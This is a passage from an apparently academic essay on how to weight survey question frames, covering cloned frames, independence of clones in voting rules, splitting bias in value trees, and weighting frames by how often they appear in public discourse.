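Delemazure and colleagues also consider 24 scorers, of which 20 are strongly correlated with one another and four are independent. The average then depends mostly on the group of 20. If those 20 were exact clones, the error variance would be about 0.70, compared with 0.20 if the average counted each distinct scorer once. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them can make shared mistakes worse. A mistake that doubles one independent scorer's estimate doubles the product, but the same mistake by k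 correlated scorers multiplies it by 2^k.

A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the lowest and highest answers and averages the rest. It looks more promising because it may discard an unusual answer. Consider five hypothetical frames that give support of 22.5%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 64%. The table shows the effect of adding copies of the last frame. The trimmed mean here discards 20% of the answers at each end, rounded down, which is one answer at each end in every case.

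| Copies added | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.3% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 42.5% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 49.6% | 45.0% |
| 3 | 49.8% | 52.0% | 54.5% |
| 4 | 51.4% | 53.7% | 64.0% |

Trimming removes the 64% answer from the original list, but once that answer has been copied, trimming removes only one of the two and counts the other. It also still removes the 22.5% answer at the bottom, so with three copies the trimmed mean passes 50% while the ordinary mean is still just below. The median moves less than either mean for the first two copies, then jumps. Using the trimmed mean or the median assumes that an answer shared by many frames is more trustworthy than an isolated one. That is reasonable for independent measurements, but here the answers agree because someone repeated a frame.

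### When people choose the weights themselves

A panel asked to judge how much each frame should count could notice that two phrases say much the same thing. Research in decision analysis gives some reason to doubt that using a panel would avoid the problem, although that research concerns the weights people put on objectives, not frames.

Decision analysts often draw a value tree, a diagram that divides broad objectives into more specific attributes. "Environment", for example, might divide into pollution and urban scenery. The weight of an objective should not depend on how finely the tree divides it. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested whether it does. They asked people to weight the attributes in trees that all had three objectives but divided them into three, four, five or six attributes.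 People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree. The bias appeared with several ways of eliciting weights, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgments of whole options. Weber and colleagues suggest that describing an objective in detail makes it more salient and easier to recall.

Later researchers call this the splitting bias. In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen (1998) gives results from an experiment with two objectives. When neither was divided, they received average weights of 0.53 and 0.47. When one was divided into two attributes and the other into four, the objective with four received an average weight of 0.64, close to the 0.67 it would have received if all six attributes had been weighted equally.

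That average doesn't show that each person was biased. One participant in the same experiment gave the objective with four attributes a little under 0.8 in both versions of the tree. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that averages across large groups tend towards even weights anyway, and so reveal little about individual behaviour. But Pöyhönen found that individuals' weights changed with the structure of the tree, and that dividing an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it. For a planner who uses the panel's average, the group figure is the one that matters, whatever its cause.

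There are two main explanations. Jacobi and Hobbs, in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007), propose that people start by dividing the weight equally at each branching of the tree, then adjust towards their real priorities, but not far enough. Someone who thinks two objectives matter equally, but sees one as four attributes and the other as two, would start by giving the first a weight of 0.67. Adjusting halfway to 0.5 would leave it at about 0.58. Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), stress that people's numbers mainly reflect the order of the attributes and understate how strongly they prefer one to another. The analyst then rescales the numbers to add up to one. Suppose a person gives one objective 100 points and the other 90, so the second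 has a weight of 0.47. If the tree divides the second into four parts and the person scores them at 90, 80, 70 and 60, its weight rises to 300/400, or 0.75. Each score looks sensible, but the second objective now adds four scores to the total instead of one.

Warnings don't reliably prevent the bias. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, found five experimental studies of splitting, and all five reported different weights for divided and undivided objectives. The bias persisted in some studies even though researchers told participants to avoid it. One of the five, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, involved a real decision about regulating a lake and river system and included local residents as well as students. Pöyhönen reports that greater familiarity with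 the method can reduce such biases, but her groups were small and she calls the evidence preliminary.

Grouping the entries can produce the opposite error. In hierarchical weighting, people first weight the main objectives and then divide each objective's weight among its parts. If one objective has two parts and another has five, and all seven matter equally, each part should get about 0.14. Equal weights on the two objectives, split evenly, would instead give 0.25 to each part of the first and 0.10 to each part of the second. Marttunen and colleagues call this the asymmetry bias. They examined 61 environmental and energy decisions, most of which used hierarchical weighting, and compared the largest and smallest branches of uneven trees using 103 sets of weights. In 71% of the sets, the average attribute in the smallest branch had more weight than the average attribute in the largest.

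These were real decisions, not controlled experiments, so the small branches may sometimes have contained the more important attributes. The example is still relevant to frames. If a planner groups all the phrases that mention the poor and gives the group a single share, a phrase that raises a separate consideration will lose influence along with the mere rewordings. Weights that let similar frames share influence must avoid both this error and the splitting bias.

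### Fixing the list in advance

Defenders of equal weights can answer that manipulation is possible only if people can extend the list. A statistical agency could publish its frames before collecting any answers and refuse later additions. Nobody could then add "caring for the poor" after seeing that the average had fallen short. Readers could also check the list for obvious padding and recalculate the average with other weights. A fixed list also makes results easier to compare from year to year.

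But a fixed, public list can contain duplicates from the start. Suppose one agency publishes "welfare" and two close variants of "assistance to the poor", while another publishes "assistance to the poor" and two close variants of "welfare". If close variants get the same answers, the first agency reports 50.2% and the second 36.3%. Both have followed their rules, possibly without intending to favour a side. Equal weighting gives no reason to prefer one list to the other, so the partition problem remains.

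Fixing the list also moves the contest to the drafting stage. In Houston, the fight over affirmative action took place before the vote, when the council chose the wording. A public list of ten frames would give interested groups ten wordings to fight over, and they could use the formula to calculate how many they needed.

An agency also cannot sensibly refuse every later addition to its list of frames. A new argument may enter public debate, or researchers may discover that the original list lacked a frame needed to reveal what people prefer, as in Benkert and Netzer's search-engine example. An agency that admits new frames needs a way to tell them from reworded old ones, while refusing all additions would keep out duplicates but leave any gaps in the original list unfilled.

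## Independence of clones in voting, and what a cloned frame is

Voting theorists have long had a test, designed for candidates, for telling a new entry from a copy of an old one. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) begins with a school election. At age 12, Tideman was running for class treasurer against Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If Charlotte's supporters all preferred Michelle to him, he would have lost 23 to 13 without the extra nomination.

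Tideman defines clones by how voters rank them. Two or more candidates (but not all the candidates) form a set of clones if no voter ranks an outsider between two of them or tied with one of them. Voters can disagree about which clone is best, and about whether the clones are any good, as long as nobody else comes between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if it meets two conditions:

- A member of a set of clones wins if and only if some member of the set wins after one of them leaves the ballot.
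- A candidate outside the set wins if and only if that candidate still wins after any one of the clones leaves the ballot.

So an extra clone may take victory from another clone, but it can't give victory to the set or take it away.

### Splitting votes and padding ballots

Plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first choices wins, fails this test. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. Then A′ joins the ballot, and all 60 of A's supporters rank both A and A′ above B. If 35 of them put A first and 25 put A′ first, B wins with 40 votes.

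Something like this may have happened in Oregon's 1934 election for governor, which *Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) uses as its example. Peter Zimmerman lost the Republican primary and then ran as an independent. He received 95,519 votes and the Republican, Joe Dunne, received 86,923, but the Democrat won with 116,677. The totals don't prove that Zimmerman and Dunne were clones, because the ballots recorded only first choices. Some of Zimmerman's supporters may have preferred the Democrat to Dunne.

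The Borda count errs in the opposite direction. On each ballot, a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked lower. Suppose 55 voters prefer A to B and 45 prefer B to A, so A wins by 55 points to 45. Then B′ enters, and every voter ranks it just below B.

| Voters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A, B, B′ | 110 | 55 | 0 |
| 45 | B, B′, A | 0 | 90 | 45 |
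| Total | | 110 | 145 | 45 |

B now beats A by 145 to 110, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Berker and colleagues call plurality "clone-negative", because clones hurt a candidate's chances, and the Borda count "clone-positive", because clones help. Equal weighting of frames is closer to the Borda count here, since each copy of a frame moves the average towards that frame's answer.

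### Rules that pass

The alternative vote, or instant-runoff voting, is independent of clones. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to the next candidate on each ballot, until someone has a majority. Tideman proves independence by noting that when a clone drops out, its votes go to another clone for as long as one remains, so the last clone ends up with the votes it would have had as the only clone on the ballot. In the plurality example, A′ drops out first, its 25 votes go to A, and A wins by 60 to 40.

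Tideman also proposed a new rule, ranked pairs. It compares the candidates two at a time and accepts the results in order, from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle with those already accepted. He proved that the rule is independent of clones except in some cases involving ties. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, removed these exceptions with a special tie-breaking procedure. The Schulze method, which compares candidates by their strongest chains of head-to-head victories, is also independent of clones. Two older rules, minimax and Young's, handle pairs of clones but not sets of three or more, so testing a rule with a single copy is not enough.

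Composition consistency is a stronger requirement than independence of clones because it also settles which clone should win. It requires the result to be the same as if the rule had first treated each set of clones as one candidate, then chosen among the members of the winning set. If B's 40 supporters in the plurality example all prefer A′ to A, the alternative vote still elects A. But the clones as a group beat B by 60 to 40, and A′ beats A by 65 to 35, so composition consistency requires A′ to win. Ranked pairs elects A′.

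### Frames act like voters

In an election, voters rank candidates. In a frame average, the answers under each frame evaluate the options, so frames correspond to voters and options to candidates. Duplicating a frame is therefore like letting one person vote twice, which Tideman's criterion doesn't address.

A frame average can handle cloned options well but cloned frames badly. It values each option separately, so adding an option with the same utility as an existing one under every frame doesn't change the values of the others. But adding one copy of the "assistance to the poor" frame raises the working average for more spending by about seven points. Ranked pairs is independent of clones, yet it has the same problem if a planner treats the frames as voters. Less spending is preferred under "welfare" and more spending under "assistance to the poor", which is a tie. Copying the second frame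 makes it two to one for more spending.

Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* defines a voting rule as false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting additional votes, whether or not they match the first. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) divides this into a weaker property, immunity to duplicate votes, and a stronger one that also covers multiple votes that differ. For frames, the weaker property corresponds to protection against exact duplicates, and the stronger one to protection against any additional frames, including near-duplicates.

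Very few rules satisfy the stronger property. Conitzer adds the requirements that the rule treat all alternatives alike and that no voter ever do better by staying at home. The only rules left pick an alternative at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, they draw two alternatives at random and pick the one that every voter prefers, or toss a coin if the voters disagree, even if they split ninety-nine to one. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) describes such rules as unresponsive to voters' preferences and examines what changes if extra votes have a cost. Such a cost offers little hope for frames, because rewording a phrase takes almost no effort.

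These rules resemble unanimity across frames, which is safe from copies for the same reason: it acts only on complete agreement.

The results are this bleak partly because the rule uses only the ballots, so it can't distinguish one person's second vote from the vote of somebody else who agrees. Ignoring repeated ballots would be unfair. If 60 people vote for A and 40 for B, deleting the repeats leaves one ballot for each option, and the majority loses its advantage even though each of the 60 has a claim to be counted.

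Frames don't obviously have such a claim. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, discuss a similar case in the testing of AI models. A benchmark scores each model on a list of tasks and combines the scores, so the tasks act like voters. But nobody owes the tasks equal treatment, and some are much alike, so Berriaud and Wattenhofer suggest that similar tasks share their weight. This fits Naik and Reck's reason for not applying anonymity to frames, which was that frames have no objective population to count. If a phrase did inherit a claim from the people who use it, that would be a reason to count its users, and adding the phrase to a surveyor's list a second time doesn't give it more users.

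Unlike a voting rule, a planner can also read the wordings of the frames and compare them. The planner can then try to discount additions that repeat a listed frame and give full weight to those that raise something new. Conitzer's result doesn't rule this out, because it concerns rules that must resist every kind of extra vote using only the votes.

### What carries over from clones to frames

Tideman's second condition, that clones must not affect outsiders, applies well to frames. Let C be the set of a listed frame and all its exact duplicates. Adding another duplicate should not change the weight of any frame outside C. Since the weights add up to one, the total weight on C then stays the same too. All the frames in C produce the same answers, so the frame average can't change, however that weight is divided among them.

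Composition consistency also has a counterpart, which is to average the answers within each group of similar frames and then average the group results. In the 1984 figures, "assistance to the poor" (64.1%) and "caring for the poor" (69.6%) average 66.9%. Averaging that with 24.4% for "welfare" gives 45.6%, compared with 44.3% without "caring for the poor" and 52.7% if all three wordings are weighted equally.

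But Tideman's definition of a clone doesn't carry over. He could identify clones from the ballots, because voters rank the candidates and one can check whether an outsider ever comes between two of them. Nobody ranks the frames. The planner needs some other way of deciding that two frames belong together, and there are at least three candidates:

- **Same wording.** The two questions use the same words, apart from trivial changes.
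- **Same answers.** Every person gives the same answer under both frames about every option.
- **Same considerations.** The two frames bring the same facts, values and associations to people's minds.

### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Survey answers can change depending on whether a question says "forbid" or "not allow," though the two seem to mean the same thing. Bartels reports three experiments from the mid-1970s in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave the two wordings to different groups of Americans. Between 44% and 48% would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, while about half as many would "forbid" it.

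These two frames are duplicates if that means having nearly the same wording, since one short phrase replaces another with the same literal meaning. They clearly aren't if duplicates must get the same answers, because at least 23% of people would answer differently under the two wordings, taking 46% and 23% as round figures and assuming that the groups were alike. It is harder to say whether the wordings raise the same considerations. Both bring up communism and free speech. "Forbid" sounds harsher, but the percentages don't show whether people were reacting to the tone or thinking about different considerations.

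Treating the pair as duplicates would also leave open how to divide their shared weight, which makes no difference for exact duplicates but could decide the result here. Suppose the two wordings share a weight of one half, and an unrelated frame gets the other half. The pair contributes 23 points to the average support for stopping the speech if its whole share goes to "not allow", and 11.5 if it all goes to "forbid". Grouping the frames therefore still requires a choice of weights within the group.

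Small additions to a question can matter as much as substitutions. In the disease problem, the certain programme is usually described as saving 200 people, with no mention of the other 400. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, describe an experiment in which Anton Kühberger added that 400 people would not be saved, and the framing effect disappeared. The added clause followed from what the question already said, so a measure based on wording or logic would probably treat the complete and incomplete versions as near-duplicates, although people's answers suggest they are not.

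### Unrelated frames with equal totals

The opposite problem arises when two different frames happen to get the same result. Suppose one question about spending on the poor mentions children's health, another mentions street crime, and 40% of respondents say "too little" under each. Adding the crime frame to a frame average of these totals has the same effect as adding a copy of the health frame.

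The totals can be equal even if individuals answer differently under the two frames. The 40% who say "too little" under one frame might be the same people as under the other, or the two groups might not overlap, so anywhere from none to 80% of the population could change their answer. A split-ballot survey can't distinguish these cases, so equal totals aren't enough to show that two frames are exact duplicates.

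Suppose researchers establish that everyone would answer both questions the same way. The frames are then exact duplicates under the definition based on answers, even though one is about health and the other about crime. One could argue that they should share their weight, because the second frame reveals no preference that the first didn't. But a preference that survives a complete change of subject seems better established than one that survives a change of synonym. If the planner is estimating which preference is the true one, agreement between unrelated frames might be real evidence, much as two witnesses provide more evidence than one who repeats himself. Of the two definitions, only the one based on considerations can distinguish a change of subject from a change of synonym.

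### What a frame brings to mind

The considerations a frame brings to mind seem closest to what makes repetition objectionable, though it is hard to find out what people consider. A planner who hears about waste three times in slightly different words has heard only one point.

Bartels assumes that "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" name the same programmes. Gregory Huber and Celia Paris tested this assumption in 2013 and found that the two phrases tend to bring different programmes to mind. If so, the frames are not duplicates, except perhaps on a definition based on wording, and it is less clear that they frame the same question. A legislator may use both phrases for the same budget lines, but if respondents are judging different lists of programmes, the frame average combines support for one list with support for another.

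Frames can also differ in what they reveal about the person who chose them. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish logically equivalent frames, where if one is true the other must be, from information equivalent frames, which convey the same information relevant to the choice. A treatment with an 85% survival rate necessarily has a 15% mortality rate. But a doctor is more likely to mention survival if the treatment saves more patients than the alternatives, so the patient can learn something about how the treatment compares from the doctor's choice of words.

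They cite evidence that speakers choose frames this way. In one study, people playing the part of supervisors gave a research team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Other participants, asked to describe a team to a manager, were more likely to report its successes rather than its failures if they knew it was a strong team. A supervisor who responds to the positive description may therefore be sensibly inferring that the team is strong.

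This makes it harder to say whether "forbid" and "not allow" are clones, since words with the same literal meaning may still convey different information. One guess is that some respondents take "forbid" to imply that somebody is proposing a new ban. In a survey, the computer or interviewer assigns the wording at random, so it isn't evidence of anyone's opinion. But respondents usually don't know this and may rely on habits that work well in conversation.

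McKenzie and colleagues also asked people whether different answers were reasonable. Participants rated ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% rated the two descriptions differently. When the researchers showed them the descriptions side by side and explained that only the framing differed, just 15% of participants changed their ratings. If people keep different answers after seeing that the descriptions are equivalent, a planner has some reason not to merge the frames based on logic alone.

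The table applies the three definitions to four pairs of frames.

| Pair | Same wording? | Same answers? | Same considerations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forbid" and "not allow" | Nearly | No, a gap of more than 20 points | Unclear |
| Unrelated frames with equal totals | No | Unknown without each person's answers | No |
| "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" | All but one phrase | No, a gap of about 40 points | No, if Huber and Paris are right |
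| "Assistance to the poor" and "caring for the poor" | Nearly | Close, a gap of 5.5 points | Probably |

Only the last pair comes close on all three definitions, and even there the judgment about considerations is an informal one.

### One dissenting ballot

No pair in the table is known to consist of exact duplicates. Exact clones are also hard to find among candidates. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) found no perfect clones in 1,070 Scottish local elections, even though parties there often put up several candidates. Two candidates are not perfect clones if even one voter ranks another candidate between them.

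When that happens, the guarantee can fail completely. Delemazure proves this with an example that works for any number of voters. With 1,001 voters, it looks like this:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 500 | a, b, c |
| 500 | c, b, a |
| 1 | a, c, b |

Only the last voter separates a from b, so they are as close to being clones as two candidates can be without being clones. In head-to-head contests, a beats both of the others by 501 to 500, and c beats b by 501 to 500. If a wins the election and then withdraws, its near-clone b should win, but the majority prefers c. If b or c wins and then withdraws, the other should win, because b and c are perfect clones, but the majority prefers a. So if independence of clones extends to candidates whom one voter in a thousand separates, any rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates must violate it in this example.

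The rules do better in practice. Using only the Scottish ballots that ranked every candidate, Delemazure looked at pairs of candidates that at most 20% of voters separated. In 99.4% of these pairs, both candidates came from the same party. The alternative vote and ranked pairs satisfied the extended criterion for 94% of the pairs, compared with 84% for plurality and the Borda count. So the rules that pass Tideman's test are also more reliable with near-clones, although nothing guarantees this.

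Exact duplicates of a frame are at least as fragile. In a survey of 1,500 people, one person who distinguishes "caring for the poor" from "assistance to the poor" is enough to make them different frames. Even the identical question asked twice might fail the test, since people don't always give the same answer. Comparing the probability of each answer instead of the answer itself avoids this problem. Berriaud and Wattenhofer make the same complaint about independence of clones and false-name-proofness, calling both "very brittle" because neither offers any protection once a copy contains a little noise. Exact duplicates can still show that a rule is defective, since a rule that mishandles a perfect copy will hardly do better with an imperfect one. But handling perfect copies correctly shows little about how a rule will handle the copies people actually write.

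Relaxing the definition requires a way to measure small differences. Delemazure uses two measures for candidates: the share of voters who rank anyone else between the pair, and the average number of candidates ranked between them. These can give very different results. If one voter in ten ranks 98 others between two candidates and the rest rank none, the first measure is only 0.1 but the second is 9.8. The same choice arises with frames. Suppose one rewording changes the utility of an option by 50 points for a tenth of the population and has no effect on anyone else, while a second changes it by one point for four people in ten. The first rewording is the closer duplicate if we count the people affected, but the second is closer if we take the average change, which is 0.4 points rather than 5.

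### Approximate clones

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, offer a definition that doesn't depend on exact agreement. They study a method of training chatbots in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm learns a score for each answer from the comparisons. The standard algorithm ranks answers much as the Borda count does and has a similar weakness. In one of their examples, answer a leads answer b by 1.59 to 1.50. People prefer b to a third answer, c, 64% of the time, but prefer a to c only 45% of the time. Adding a copy of c therefore adds 0.64 to b's score and 0.45 to a's, which puts b ahead by 2.14 to 2.04.

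Exact copies are easy to deal with, because one can pool the data on them before running the algorithm. But a chatbot rarely produces the same text twice. It is more likely to replace an adjective with a synonym. Procaccia and colleagues therefore define approximate clones as two alternatives that meet both of these conditions:

- They are very close on a stated measure of distance, such as the distance between numerical representations of two texts.
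- Every person who judges them values them very similarly.

Under this definition, neither of the difficult cases counts as a pair of cloned frames. "Forbid" and "not allow" are close in wording, but people answer them differently. The health and crime frames might get similar answers, but they differ in content. "Caring for the poor" and "assistance to the poor" plausibly meet both conditions, though the survey totals alone can't confirm that people answer them similarly.

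Procaccia and colleagues then ask that an algorithm be robust to approximate clones. They state this requirement for alternatives, which correspond to candidates, but it can take the same form for frames. For every frame set and every tolerance δ above zero, there must be a distance ε above zero such that adding a frame within ε of a listed one changes no option's frame average by more than δ. Equal weights fail even at distance zero, because adding an exact copy of a frame can change the average. Weighting methods built on this idea try to prevent this by making close frames share their influence.

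Procaccia and colleagues require this stability only when the data accurately reflect people's preferences. Otherwise, adding a clone may provide useful new data. Likewise, in a survey, the respondents who hear "caring for the poor" are additional people, and their answers may correct for an unlucky sample of those who heard "assistance to the poor". A change in the average for that reason doesn't mean the weights are wrong.

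In the formal model, the second condition follows from the first by assumption. If d is the distance between two alternatives, nobody's valuations of them may differ by more than K × d, where K is a fixed number. This assumption is doubtful for frames if d measures wording. Suppose a measure from 0 to 1 puts "forbid" and "not allow" 0.05 apart. Their answers differ by 23 points, so K must be at least 0.23/0.05, or 4.6. But then two frames at a distance of 0.2 could differ by as much as 92 points, so knowing that two frames are close would tell us almost nothing about their answers. A useful measure for frames has to put "forbid" and "not allow" further apart, so someone must check it against people's answers and not only against a dictionary.

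The requirement also allows ε, the safe distance, to depend on the frame set and the tolerance. A rule could satisfy it and still react strongly to "caring for the poor" if ε for that list is smaller than the gap between any two phrases a surveyor would write. The requirement also limits only the effect of adding one frame, and someone who wants to move the average can add ten. Whether a rule resists padding in practice depends on how large ε is for real wordings and whether the effect stays small as more copies are added.

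## Weights by how often a frame occurs in public discourse

Anyone can lengthen a list of frames in a few minutes, but changing how a whole country talks about an issue takes more work. That difference is the main attraction of discourse-frequency weights. If c_f of the N framed statements in the chosen body of text or speech use frame f, its weight is

w_f = c_f / N.

Suppose, with invented frequencies, that 70% of statements about spending on the poor use "welfare" and 30% use "assistance to the poor". The frame average is then 0.7 × 22.5 + 0.3 × 64, or about 35%. A surveyor who adds a phrase that nobody uses must give it a weight of zero.

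### What to count

The surveyor chooses the body of text, the period and the unit of counting, and each choice can change the result. The Berkeley Media Studies Group's *A new debate on affirmative action* (1998) covers 217 pieces printed between 1 September and 15 November 1997. Of these, 86 were mainly about the Houston referendum and only 19 about college admissions. Weights from those eleven weeks would largely reflect how people argued about one city's contracts and jobs, so they would be a poor guide for a survey about universities.

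A surveyor can count the statements that people publish or the audiences those statements reach. Suppose 70 of every 100 statements say "welfare" and 30 say "assistance to the poor". If each "welfare" statement appears in a newspaper with 10,000 readers, and each "assistance to the poor" statement in a broadcast with 100,000 viewers, people read "welfare" 700,000 times and hear "assistance to the poor" 3 million times. Counting audiences instead of statements lowers the weight on "welfare" from 70% to 19% and raises the frame average from 35% to 56%. With a threshold of 50%, the legislature raises spending only if the surveyor counts audiences.

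Even routine data cleaning involves a choice of this kind. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, removed almost identical articles from their collection of news stories because they wanted varied texts. This suited their purpose of comparing methods for finding frames. But if fifty newspapers print the same agency report, such cleaning makes the report's frame count once instead of fifty times.

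### Finding frames in a body of text

A computer can count a word or phrase such as "welfare", but many frames have no fixed wording. An article can suggest that poor people are to blame for their poverty without using any particular word, so someone has to read it and judge whether it uses the frame.

Kunjar and colleagues studied American news coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of them read 100 articles and wrote a codebook that defined seven frames, such as failures by public health agencies and personal stories from affected communities. They then coded 100 articles separately, recording whether each frame appeared at least once in each article. After discussing their disagreements, they coded the articles again.

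Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the share of judgments on which two coders agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives some of the results, comparing the two people with each other and each program with one person's final labels.

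| Coder | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| People, first round | 86% | 0.57 |
| People, second round | 95% | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without extra training | 81% | 0.46 |
| Naïve Bayes (word counts only) | 83% | 0.28 |

The best program did about as well as people who had not yet talked to each other. The programs also tended to struggle with the frames that people found hard. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the gap may have narrowed.

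The direction of coding errors affects the weights more than their number does. If a coder mistakes ten "welfare" statements for "assistance to the poor" and ten the other way round, each frame's share stays the same, whereas ten mistakes in only one direction would change the shares. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that coding errors can bias later estimates even when agreement is high.

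Programs make one-sided errors. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) tested models on frames that present an issue in terms of time, such as urgency. A small model without training examples found 75% of the real cases, but only 21% of the cases it reported were real. It therefore reported about 3.6 times as many cases as there were (0.75/0.21). *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) audited models that label texts for social scientists. The largest errors in a label's measured frequency were between 20 and 40 percentage points. An error of that size in the weight on "welfare" would move the frame average by 8 to 17 points.

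Researchers can correct for this by coding a random sample by hand. Suppose a model labels 60% of statements as "welfare" in both the whole collection and the sample, but people label 70% of the sample that way. The researchers can then add 10 points to the model's figure for the whole collection. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes more refined versions of this correction. One stays valid however biased the model is, provided that every text had a known chance of being sampled and that no text's chance was close to zero.

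### Questions that imitate political debate

*Experimental Investigations of Opinion Frames and Survey Responses* (Kinder and Nelson, 1990) argues that a survey question should contain the frames that prevail in current political debate, even if they make the question provocative. Kinder and Nelson looked for these frames in Supreme Court decisions, speeches, political journals and earlier studies of public debate. They suspected that people often don't know how to approach an issue when a question gives no context. In their experiments, adding the rival arguments reduced "don't know" answers on two of three issues. On the third, abortion, only 9 of 614 people had failed to answer. But the answers were generally no more stable than answers given without the arguments.

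Kinder and Sanders (1990), in *Mimicking Political Debate with Survey Questions*, had already applied this approach to white Americans' views of affirmative action. Their earlier report on the same experiment, *Revitalizing the Measurement of White Americans' Racial Attitudes* (1986), gives the figures. In a 1985 national survey, all respondents heard that some people favour preferences for black workers in hiring and promotion because of past discrimination. A random half then heard that opponents say this discriminates against whites, while the rest heard that opponents say it gives black people advantages they haven't earned. A question about college quotas varied in the same way.

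| White respondents | "Discriminates against whites" | "Advantages they haven't earned" |
|---|---|---|
| Favour preferences in hiring | 12.4% | 13.8% |
| Strongly oppose them | 67.3% | 62.5% |
| Favour college quotas | 24.9% | 27.4% |
| Strongly oppose them | 53.9% | 52.9% |
| Average correlation of views on hiring with views on other race policies | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Average correlation of views on quotas with views on other race policies | 0.16 | 0.27 |

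The frame did not significantly change the level of support, but under the "advantages" frame, people's views correlated more strongly with their other opinions about race policy and with negative emotions. For example, the correlation between supporting preferences in hiring and having felt disgust at preferential treatment was −0.34 under this frame and −0.09 under the other.

Averaging across frames would hide this finding. Average support for preferences in hiring lies between 12.4% and 13.8% whatever the weights, so a surveyor who wants only the overall figure could skip counting how often each frame occurs. Frequency weights matter for questions like the one about welfare, where different frames produce very different answers.

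It's also unclear how general the shift in correlations is. Zaller looked for similar shifts in four new pairs of questions and found them in two (*Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, 1990). For example, religious conservatives were more likely than non-religious people to favour aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but only when the question mentioned stopping communism.

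### Predicting how people will be prompted

These researchers wanted realistic questions and didn't propose averaging the answers by frequency. There is, however, a fairly direct argument for doing so:

- People form an opinion on the issue under whichever frame they happen to meet.
- The chance that a person meets frame f is its share of public discourse, w_f.
- Under frame f, a share v_f of people support the policy, in daily life as in the survey.

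The expected level of support is then the sum of w_f v_f, which is the frame average. This interpretation gives the weights a meaning without having to decide which frame reveals a true preference. It also fits John Zaller and Stanley Feldman's view that people answer survey questions from whatever considerations are salient at the time.

The argument supports counting audiences instead of statements, since an article that nobody reads can't prompt anyone. It also applies only to opinions that people form during ordinary debate. In the Houston referendum, every voter saw the same wording on the ballot. Anyone predicting the result should have given that wording most of the weight, however rarely newspapers used it.

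Predicting opinion is also different from finding out what is good for people. If the weights are read as probabilities, a phrase's popularity is only weak evidence that it reveals the true preference, since campaigners may repeat a phrase because it misleads people.

### Splitting a frame does no harm

Frequency weights deal well with the duplicated frames that distort an equally weighted average. Suppose a surveyor splits a frame that occurs in c statements into two narrower frames, which occur in c₁ and c₂ statements. Each original statement now belongs to exactly one of the two, so c₁ + c₂ = c, and the two new weights add up to the old one. The weights of the other frames don't change. If people answer both narrower frames as they answered the original, the frame average stays the same.

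The 1984 survey provides a test with real near-duplicates. Let "welfare" keep 70% of the statements, and let the other 30% consist of 20% for "assistance to the poor" and 10% for "caring for the poor". The frame average is

0.7 × 24.4 + 0.2 × 64.1 + 0.1 × 69.6 = 36.9%.

If the surveyor treats the last two as one frame and asks only about "assistance to the poor", the average is 36.3%. Listing the extra phrase separately raises the average by about half a point, compared with 8.5 points under equal weights. The half-point rise remains because people answer the two phrases differently.

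Weighting frames by how often they occur avoids much of the partition problem, because redrawing the categories doesn't create new statements. This helps in practice because reasonable people divide the same debate differently. When Kunjar and colleagues used a language model to create a second codebook, it produced 11 frames, which matched only five of the seven that people had found.

The protection depends on counting each statement once. Kunjar and colleagues recorded every frame that appeared in an article, so their percentages for the seven frames add up to 140%. If a surveyor divides such percentages by their total to get weights, listing one frame as two can lower the weight of the others. Suppose five of ten articles use only "welfare" and the other five use both "assistance to the poor" and "caring for the poor". If the two phrases count as one frame, "welfare" gets a weight of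 one half. If they are listed separately, "welfare" makes up five of fifteen recorded uses and gets one third, the same as under equal weights. Coding short passages, each with a single frame, avoids the problem.

Leaving a frame out can also distort the weights. Suppose 50% of statements use "welfare", 30% "assistance to the poor" and 20% "caring for the poor". If the surveyor ignores the last group, the weight on "welfare" rises to 50/80, or 62.5%. The surveyor therefore has to assign every statement on the issue to some frame, including those with unexpected wording.

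### Repetition in the discourse

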